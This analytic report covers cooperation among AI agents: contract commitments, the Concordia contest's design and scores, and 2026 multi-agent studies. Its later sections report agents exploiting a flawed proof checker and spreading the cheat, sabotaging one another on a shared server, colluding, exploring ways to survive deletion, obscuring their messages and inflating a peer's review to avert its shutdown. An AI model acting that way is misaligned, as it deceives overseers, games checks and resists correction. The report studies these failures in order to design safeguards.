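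The programme is at an early stage. ARIA ran short exploratory projects, including Marro's, from December 2025 to February 2026. It planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but now expects it to open in early 2027. An initial specification is available for comment, and funding for tools and research is open. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs webinar 1* estimates that the technology is at readiness level 3–5 on a nine-point scale, roughly from a proof of concept to a test in a realistic setting. The goal is level 7, a working prototype in real conditions. The Arena has no results yet, so the case for the programme rests on theory and on small experiments such as those above.

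### Threats and cartels

Devices that make promises credible can also make threats credible, as ransomware illustrates. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the first agent could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time if the second agent always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. The second agent would average 1.2 by always cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else. If it always cooperates, the first agent averages 4.2, more than the 3 it could get from a fair agreement.

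The second agent could protect itself by being the first to commit to a program, choosing one that cooperates only with programs that always cooperate in return. The first agent's best option would then be to cooperate and earn 3. Agents would therefore have a reason to commit early, before they know much about the situation. But if both commit to tough programs that reject each other, both earn 1. A platform could prevent the race to commit first by accepting commitments only from an approved list or by requiring both sides to submit them simultaneously, although simultaneous submission could still produce incompatible demands.

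Enforceable contracts would also help cartels. In the two-seller pricing market, undercutting the monopoly price gained a seller $7.42 for one period. If the sellers signed a contract requiring anyone who undercut the other to pay it $8, undercutting would lose money immediately, so even sellers that disregard future profits would keep prices high. Investigators might struggle to find such a contract if it ran inside sealed hardware or between anonymous accounts. ARIA itself warns that teaching agents cryptography may help misaligned agents or criminals "collude and cartelise against humans".

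Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about another kind of collusion, between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. If each can report the other's misconduct but both do better by staying silent, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is the outcome to prevent. They suggest that designers control how much such agents can learn about each other. Trading partners may need to learn more about each other, so the right amount of transparency depends on the agents' roles. This becomes difficult to manage when the same model trades with a partner and later audits it.

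Law and platform rules could also restrict which contracts anyone will enforce. A marketplace could refuse to run an agreement that fixes prices or punishes someone for rejecting a demand, and a bank could refuse to release money under terms it cannot inspect. But a public blockchain runs any valid program, so the parties to a forbidden contract could move it there. The marketplace or bank would also be an intermediary with access to private terms, and Scaling Trust aims to make such intermediaries unnecessary. A possible compromise is a zero-knowledge proof that a contract belongs to a permitted class. Someone would still have to define that class precisely enough for a computer to check, and a price-fixing agreement can look much like an ordinary promise to compensate a partner.

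## The Concordia contest, a test of cooperation with strangers

Contracts can make cooperation worthwhile, but many agents will meet without a contract or any shared history. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ran the Concordia contest to test how well language-model agents cooperate with strangers.

A test of cooperation has to measure how others fare as well as how the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, an agent that defects against a partner that cooperates raises its own score from 3 to 5, but the pair's total falls from 6 to 5. The partners also have to be strangers, because two copies of one agent might coordinate perfectly just by always taking the first option on a list, and then fail with a partner that has a different habit.

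### Melting Pot's held-out partners

The contest took its method from Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) divides each test scenario into a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical part of the game, such as the map, the objects and the rules for how they move. The background population consists of the players who are not under test. Developers may train their agents on the substrate, but the agents first meet the background players during the test, when they can no longer learn.

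Suppose a developer trains eight copies of an agent to pick apples in an orchard, and they learn to leave enough fruit for the trees to regrow. The testers then replace three copies with unfamiliar agents that strip every tree. They use the average score of the other five to judge whether those copies still leave fruit when others don't, which the developer could not have learned from the original eight. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this design, typically mixing familiar and unfamiliar agents.

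A later competition based on these tests attracted more than 600 participants, and *Melting Pot Contest* reports that several entries beat the established baselines. But Melting Pot's agents cannot use words to make promises or arguments, which agents that trade for people will do routinely.

### A language model as game master

Concordia, a software library introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), runs simulations as a written story instead of on a map. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a language model decides what happens. This model is called the game master, after the storyteller in games like Dungeons & Dragons. As *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) explains, the game master reads each agent's intended action, writes a statement of the resulting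 event, moves the clock forward and updates the variables that the simulation tracks, such as how much money each character has.

This lets agents take actions the designers never listed. A fruit seller could offer to carry a rival's pears to the next town in return for a discount, which a fixed menu of actions like Magentic Marketplace's would not allow. The disadvantage is that a language model has to decide whether the offer was serious, whether the rival accepted it and whether the pears arrived.

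### Five situations and two kinds of company

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which controls what the model sees, remembers and calculates. This prevented richer teams from winning with a better model, but it also makes the results weak evidence of what the best models could do, even in 2024.

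The organisers built the scenarios from five situations and noted in advance which abilities each should require.

| Situation | What the characters do | Abilities it should require |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and a pub may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information, using social networks |
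| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers strike for higher pay or keep earning today's wage | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must satisfy their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones. These had different times, places and numbers of players, and the agents had new partners, but the five underlying problems were the same. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in practice, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to the public scenarios.

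Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most of the characters were copies of the agent under test and a few were background agents. If the background agents exploited others, this mode tested whether a cooperative majority could resist them. In visitor mode, the agent under test was in the minority and had to work out how the others did things. For example, if four friends always meet at the pub nearest the station, a visitor who argues for the best pub may end up alone. The organisers based the background agents on common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate.

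### One sale, from prompt to score

Smith and colleagues quote a haggling session in the fictional town of Fruitville. An entry called shuqing_bossy played Maeve Parsnipvale, who was selling bruised apples to another merchant, Linnea. The sale went through these steps:

1. The simulation gave Maeve a life history with memories, a personality and a social position. The team that wrote the agent could not tailor it to this history.
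2. The game master described Maeve's surroundings to her in prose and told her what had just happened.
3. The team's code combined this description with Maeve's memories and sent a prompt to Gemma.
4. Gemma wrote Maeve's words. She said she had paid two coins for each apple and asked for one and a half. When Linnea wanted to pay one, Maeve suggested one and a quarter.
5. The two reached an agreement, and a language model that served as the scorer turned the outcome into a number.
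6. The organisers rescaled the number so that 0 was the worst result theoretically possible in the scenario and 1 the best.

The last step uses the formula

score = (result − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible).

As an invented example, suppose each apple cost Maeve 1 coin, Linnea can resell it for 2, and the rules allow any price from 0.50 to 2.50. Each merchant's profit can then range from −0.50 to 1.50 coins per apple.

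| Outcome | Maeve's profit | Maeve's score | Linnea's profit | Linnea's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sale at 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Sale at 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sale at 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |

Any sale gives the pair an average score of 0.5, so even perfect cooperation would not raise their average above 0.5. Maeve gets the full score only by persuading Linnea to pay more than the apples are worth to Linnea. With these payoffs, Maeve is also lying when she says she paid two coins, and her score goes up if Linnea believes her.

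The scoring therefore only partly fits the contest's stated aim. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the ranking it describes uses the agent's own average returns. Smith and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the scenarios are designed so that an agent should do well only if it finds mutual gains. That is convincing for friends choosing a pub, since nobody gains by sitting there alone, but less so for haggling, where one side's extra coin comes from the other. A future contest could also report how much partners earn with the agent under test, compared with a standard agent in its place.

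### Results

The average score was 0.426. It was poor in most scenarios but almost 0.9 in one. As the fruit example shows, the highest score for one character may be incompatible with a high score for another, so 0.426 does not mean that agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation.

Comparisons between agents are more informative. The organisers used Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A lead of *d* points implies that the higher-rated agent will do better in

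1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of comparisons. The top entry had 1588 points and the "rational agent" that served as the baseline had 1477, so the top entry should win about 65% of the time. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* counts 15 entries that did better than the best baseline, but Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better.

The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played one another. Their order changed a great deal, although ratings from the two rounds are not directly comparable because the opponents differed.

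| Agent | Approach | Place in first round | Elo in final |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Looks for common ground while keeping its own profit in mind | 4 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Works out the situation, then reasons about it with a prompt based on game theory | 2 | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | Rates the possible loss from each action and minimises it | 5 | 1533 |
| super_agent | Considers the others' mental states and avoids risk | 3 | 1476 |
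| Rational agent | Baseline | 16 | 1459 |
| Megamind | Chooses one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents | 1 | 1433 |

Megamind ranked first with the organisers' background agents, but in the final, against strong rivals, it ranked last by Elo and fourth by other methods. Doing well with one group of strangers is apparently a poor predictor of doing well with another. The contest's winner ranked second in the first round under one voting rule, eighth under another and thirteenth when each run counted separately. In the final, however, every method put the same three agents on top in the same order.

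### Which abilities were weak

Smith and colleagues estimated how an agent's expected score changed when a scenario required a particular ability. Requirements for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion. The worst agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the contest's measure of norm enforcement.

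The paper describes moderate success in negotiation but also lists negotiation among the requirements that lowered scores. It gives no separate estimate for reciprocity (returning good treatment for good and bad for bad), although the contest's announcement listed it among the skills being tested.

These estimates are less precise than they look. The organisers mention following conventions only in their description of Reality Show, and coordination only in that of Pub Coordination. Agents may have done badly in those two situations for another reason, such as long conversations that confused a small model. Persuasion is mentioned for every situation except Haggling, so its estimate partly reflects how Haggling, which involves trading fruit, differs from the rest.

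Gemma may also be responsible for much of the weakness. Participants often saw agents say one thing and do another. A worker who promises to strike and then goes to work may be betraying the others, or the model may have lost track of the promise. A 2026 model would probably lose track less often, but it might also be better at deliberate betrayal. A rerun with frontier models would be the obvious way to find out, but nobody seems to have published one. Vezhnevets and Leibo, in *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*, describe an updated version of the software that researchers could use for a rerun.

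### GovSim and newer tests

*Cooperate or Collapse* introduced the GovSim simulation in 2024, the same year as the contest. The best of 15 models avoided collapse in only 54% of runs. In GovSim's fishery, each agent decides every month how many tons of fish to take from a shared lake. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tons each month forever. If they each take 12, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the same catch would empty it.

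*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeats GovSim's three settings and considers whether agents overfish because they do not foresee the consequences. One version of the prompt warns each agent that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. If the warning prevents the stock from collapsing, the agents may have overfished more from a lack of foresight than from a lack of goodwill. However, all five agents run on the same model, so GovSim tests restraint among copies rather than cooperation with strangers.

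*CoopEval* tests newer models against one another in four social dilemmas with fixed payoffs. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, all the modern models consistently defected, in most cases every time. When the researchers let successful models become more common in the population, more cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out and payoffs fell for all the models.

Agents failed in Concordia for a different reason. The contest's organisers designed most scenarios so that a skilled agent would gain by cooperating, but agents often lacked the skill. In *CoopEval*'s basic games, an agent earns more by defecting, and the models were capable enough to identify that strategy. Better models may therefore fix the failure in Concordia, while the one in *CoopEval* may still require rules such as the contracts and mediation discussed earlier.

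*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses people as the strangers. In its Bargaining Table game, two players each decide, without talking, who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, each loses 20% of it. If both claim a disk worth 10 points, for example, each loses 2 points. With five disks there are 32 ways to agree completely, and each is an equilibrium, so game theory alone does not determine which one a player should choose. The researchers paired OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices from people who had played one another. Since both sides choose at the same time, a recorded choice works as well as a live one, as long as people would play a machine the same way.

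### What a high score can hide

An agent may do well because it recognises a game from a textbook. Language models have probably read thousands of articles about the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in Reality Show. Concordia disguises its dilemmas with new characters and places, and GovSim presents the problem of overuse through fish, sheep and pollution. Disguise helps only if the agent doesn't recognise the underlying game, and some contestants gave their agents game-theoretic advice to help them recognise it. Recognising a familiar problem is a useful skill, but real negotiations seldom match a textbook. Testers could write a story that sounds like a prisoner's dilemma but has payoffs that make the usual advice wrong. Schmidt Sciences also sees important limitations in stylised games, and asks for testbeds with realistic tools and economic constraints.

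In Concordia, the game master's mistakes affect the scores. If it wrongly recorded 5% of the fruit sales in the example as failures, each mistake would lower the pair's average score from 0.5 to 0.25, and the overall average would fall by 0.0125. That is more than twice the contest's reported standard error of 0.005, which covers random variation between runs but not an error that affects all of them. A game master that favours polite or lengthy speeches would be harder to notice, because it would raise some agents' scores and lower others'. Melting Pot and *CoopEval* avoid the problem by having a program calculate the payoffs, but this limits what agents can do. As a compromise, organisers could let the language model run the conversation but require both merchants to confirm the price in a fixed format. They could also rerun a sample of scenarios with a different game master to see whether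 the ranking changes.

Agents that cooperate with each other can also be colluding against someone else. In the labour scenario, the workers succeed by acting together against their boss. Many people would approve of that, but two sellers could use the same skills to form a cartel. None of the scores described here subtracts the losses of people outside the group.

Resident mode gives agents another way to collude, because most of the characters are copies of the agent under test. An entry called Secret AIgent tried to recognise its copies and cooperate with them. Another, Sherlock, looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. They finished 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents, including the baseline, in the first round, but more capable models might be better at recognising their copies. Visitor mode provides some protection, since an agent that cooperates only with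 its copies should do badly there. Publishing separate scores for the two modes would make such an agent easier to spot.

Changes in wording can also alter how much agents cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling agents how similar they are can induce cooperation. In one version, both agents learn that they answered the same benchmark before the game and that their decision-making is, say, 90% similar. They are still told that each is trying to maximise its own points. This could be a good reason to cooperate, because an agent whose partner reasons the same way can expect the partner to reach the same decision. But the similarity information could also make a group of similar agents cooperate at the expense of everyone else.

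Every Concordia entry used the same model, yet the ratings ranged from 1412 to 1588, which shows the influence of prompts and surrounding code. The organisers changed the time and place of a story, but this tests only part of that sensitivity. They could also keep the story and payoffs fixed, run each scenario with several paraphrases of the instructions, and report the range of scores. If an agent scores 0.6 with one paraphrase and 0.3 with another, its average of 0.45 poorly predicts how it will treat a stranger.

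## Groups of agents in a shared workspace

The characters in Concordia could affect one another only through a game master, but agents that work on the same project can copy each other's methods and delete each other's files. Three organisations studied such groups in 2026. Google DeepMind let 100 agents work on the same list of mathematical problems. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude agents with incompatible instructions met on the same server. Emergence AI left groups of agents in simulated towns for about two weeks.

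The table lists what the researchers varied, because only those comparisons can support claims about causes.

| Study | Groups | Length | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 100 agents, one list of problems | 85 minutes | Nothing |
| Anthropic | Three agents, one server | Up to four hours | The model |
| Emergence AI, first round | Ten agents in each of five towns | Up to 15 days | The model |
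| Emergence AI, second round | Seven or eight towns | 16 days | The model |

DeepMind's agents all worked for the same researchers, so they were not a multi-principal system. But they competed for problems, much as agents of rival firms compete for customers.

### How a cheat spread through a shared library

DeepMind's "A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms" (September 2026) began as a study of collaboration. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had 71 problems to prove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. They could use a public board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for bugs and complaints (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). They were told not to cheat and that any proof that tried to get around the checker would be rejected.

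In the first 57 minutes the group correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a weakness in the automatic checker and used it to get a bogus proof accepted. Over the next 27 minutes the group got the remaining 34 problems marked as solved this way, about twice as fast as before.

The cheat spread mainly through the library. The platform published every accepted proof automatically, so agents that looked there for good techniques found the cheat, and the checker had apparently approved it. Some copied it into their own notes, and agents later passed it on in private messages. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the breakdown:

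- 9 agents ignored the instructions and used the cheat.
- 5 hesitated at first and then used it.
- 24 refused to use it and warned others, complained or stopped work.
- 62 never noticed it.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 63% resisted it. The other 14 were still enough to use up the problems, because the platform permanently locked each problem to the first agent to submit an accepted proof. An honest agent could work on a hard proof for half an hour and lose the problem to a rival's quick fake. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent's conclusion that the threat of rejection "now appears to be a bluff".

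The library, the race to submit first and the empty threat all probably contributed. DeepMind's researchers did not vary any of them, so the study cannot show which mattered most. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely.

In a later preprint, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School varied what agents saw. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models. The agents solved programming exercises that included a defective automatic test. They were told not to circumvent the test, but they could report it. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose shared records contained only legitimate work.

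This is much better evidence that sharing accepted work can spread cheating. But Vaid planted the first violation in most of his experiments, so the 94% measures how readily cheating spreads, not how often it starts. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a colleague's shortcut succeed in 84 trials and identified the test as faulty every time, but other models were far more susceptible.

A platform could delay publishing accepted work and use the time for a second check. In DeepMind's run, a 30-minute delay would have been longer than the whole episode. The delay would also slow the spread of good techniques, and agents could still send the cheat to each other privately.

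### Complaints that nobody could act on

The checker did not fully verify that a proof established the intended statement. Several agents, including two that had used the cheat, proposed stronger checks. According to The Next Web, DeepMind's researchers doubt that repairing checkers is enough, because agents that look for weaknesses are fast and persistent. This seems too pessimistic for formal mathematics, where a computer can check a proof very thoroughly. Their doubt is more justified for a market report or a negotiation, where no program can fully check the result.

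Another AI system could review such work, but rejecting bad work does not necessarily stop agents from submitting it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rules. Rejection alone may be too weak a penalty, because an agent that loses nothing when caught has a reason to cheat even if the chance of success is small.

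The 24 agents that resisted in DeepMind's study had good evidence. One traced the false proofs through the library, messaged its peers, filed bug reports and refused to continue until the organisers had restored the system's integrity. Another ran its own test to confirm the weakness, warned everyone on the public board, filed a report and left the simulation. But nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run, and the agents had no way to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat.

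One-step challenges, like those in the warranty market, might have helped. In a shared library, a challenge could reopen the problem until a separate, stricter checker examined the disputed proof. Dishonest agents could challenge honest proofs too, so failed challenges would need a penalty. The penalty should be small, because the court in the DeepSeek barter market deterred even victims with a clear case.

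DeepMind's researchers favour graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to set, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. The ideas come from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Under graduated sanctions, an agent might receive a warning for its first false proof and a suspension for its second. This works well in a village where people fish together for decades, but the proposal is untested among agents in a shared workspace. The agents may run out of problems before a second offence, and an owner can replace a suspended agent with a new copy.

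The researchers also advise against cutting off communication. The cheat spread through the library and the board, but honest agents also used them to find it and warn others. The researchers think agents without legitimate channels tend to create hidden ones. Clark describes a case from June 2026 in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were only supposed to read the web. A swarm of OpenAI agents later hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident, which METR (2026) investigated, shows that harmful group effects also occur outside designed studies.

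These incidents support the advice, but DeepMind did not run a comparison group without channels. Anthropic compared agents with and without a forum in a search for security flaws in open-source software. A group of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents that could talk to each other found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. In the core code, where the separate agents were told to look, both methods needed about the same amount of computing per flaw. The forum therefore helped mainly by broadening the search, since the group chose where to look and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

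### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In an experiment, Anthropic instructed three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. Unlike DeepMind's agents, the copies did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

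The agents soon noticed that something was interfering with their work, and they assumed it was deliberate. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Anthropic saw sabotage from every model it tested but does not give a separate rate for each. Instead it counts how the episodes ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out;
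- by passivity, when all but one gave up;
- by truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop;
- without any settlement.

About 118 of 120 episodes with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or did not end. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with both Mythos models, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. A customer whose server stopped working in the meantime would still have suffered a loss. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner.

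The truces often began with a note in the project's files. An agent would apologise for its sabotage, remove the harmful code, explain that the instructions conflicted and ask for a human to decide. This was the best procedure the agents found, because only the users could say which language they wanted.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament. They wrote the program in each language, compared how the versions performed, and gave the project to the winner. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result.

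The tournament stopped the fighting, but two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking them. The winning version could also be a bad choice for everyone. If the fastest version handles a request in 2 milliseconds and the slowest in 5, users may not notice the difference, but a company whose programmers know only the slowest version's language would find every repair to the fastest one harder. A platform could allow such contests but make the result binding only after the principals approve it. It could also choose the measure itself, so that no agent could pick one that favored its own version.

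The experiment does not prove that an introduction would have prevented the fight, because Anthropic varied the model and not the agents' knowledge of each other. It is a plausible guess, though, since many truces followed once agents understood that the others had conflicting instructions. An easy test would be to tell the agents in half of the groups about each other at the start. Technical limits might help more. The server could let only one agent at a time make changes and display whose instructions that agent was following. No agent should be able to close another's account, because an agent with that power could also remove these limits.

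Assigning roles in a prompt seems to do less. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had prescribed teams, some had a chief executive who assigned the work, and others organised themselves. These differences hardly mattered, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the code but adopted few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by working on separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work.

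### Two weeks in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) object that most tests of agents resemble exams that end within minutes or hours, while agents in real use may run for weeks. Their employer, Emergence AI, sells businesses AI agents and systems that coordinate agents, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. It therefore has a commercial interest in results that make ordinary agents look unsafe.

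In the first round, published in May 2026, each of five towns had ten agents with roles such as engineer, explorer or conflict mediator. They had to act to stay alive, and the rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, gives the results for the four towns with a single model:

| Model | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
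|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within a week |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died in about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Ran for the full 15 days |

The GPT-5-mini agents almost never broke the rules, but their town was still unsafe because they did not do what they needed to survive. In the Gemini town, crime was still rising when the researchers stopped the run (Euronews, 2026).

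The fifth town mixed the models, as a real market would. Claude agents had committed no crimes among themselves, but here they stole and threatened others. This is the most relevant result for multi-principal systems, and it resembles Vaid's finding that agents copy what they see others do. But each kind of town seems to have been run only once, so a single early theft might explain much of the difference. Emergence would need to run each town many times to find out.

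A second round followed in September. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight simulations, while Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven identical worlds with different models. This time the researchers staged shocks, such as phishing attacks and a false rumour that lawmakers were about to close the town. Agents accepted false information from one another without checking it, and in one case voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion.

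The agents' language also changed. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, says that the GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, sees clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent. He may be right, but agents that keep reading their own group's messages might also exaggerate its habits without trying to hide anything. In either case, an overseer can't use unreadable messages for an audit. A town could require agents to record important decisions in a fixed format.

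The worlds used different models, but all of them experienced a shock, so it is hard to tell what the shocks caused. Verdict reports that after the first round Nitta called for a separate safety layer based on mathematical verification. The results suggest that written rules are not enough, but Emergence did not test whether such a layer would work better.

Agents in Emergence's town could vote to kill another agent without being required to check the evidence first, whereas the agents at DeepMind had good evidence of cheating but no power to stop it.

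### Can copies of a model police one another?

If every agent runs on the same model, they may all overlook the same faults. DeepMind's study gives some reason for optimism, since some copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated and others exposed the cheating. The agents may have behaved differently because each had a different mathematical persona and had worked on different problems.

Copies of a model that have similar information often make the same choice. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Matching names are harmless, but in another experiment agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and most of them decided to request a place as often as possible. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The copies were not well placed to correct one another because they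 had chosen the same bad strategy.

Shared blind spots limit peer policing. Suppose 20 copies of a model see a violation and each reports it 24% of the time, independently of the others. At least one will report it in 99.6% of cases. But if the model cannot recognise 10% of violations, the chance of a report falls to about 90%, and even 1,000 copies could not raise it above that. Adding one agent with a different model that reports half of the violations the copies cannot recognise would raise it to about 95%.

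Anderson raises a related concern for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Something in the agents' shared situation might lead many copies to misbehave at once, and complaints could then fall just as violations rose.

An agent may also notice a fault and not report it. Researchers at two University of California campuses tested seven models and found that an AI manager may inflate another agent's review if a bad one could get that agent shut down, according to Fortune (2026). Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suspect that the experiment's design encouraged this result.

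An agent that does speak up still has to convince the others. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In most of these groups, a majority vote would therefore be a poor way to judge a whistleblower's complaint.

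Making agents more suspicious could make this worse. In a separate test, one of an agent's four sources sometimes lied about which route was fastest. As that source lied more often, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Greater suspicion would protect the Sonnet agents from the lies, but it might lead them to dismiss an honest agent that disagreed with all the others.

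Peer warnings can still help. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds after he planted a violation, but warnings from rule-following agents limited the spread. DeepMind's whistleblowers had much less time, and the problems were gone before their warnings could have much effect.

Copies of a model are therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to deciding who is guilty. A few complaints from different agents could trip a circuit breaker, like those in the DeepMind proposal, and pause new submissions until a different model, ordinary code or a person had checked the disputed work. Even if no agent complained, the work could still be flawed. The operator could measure this risk by planting known violations, as Vaid did, and counting how many went unreported.
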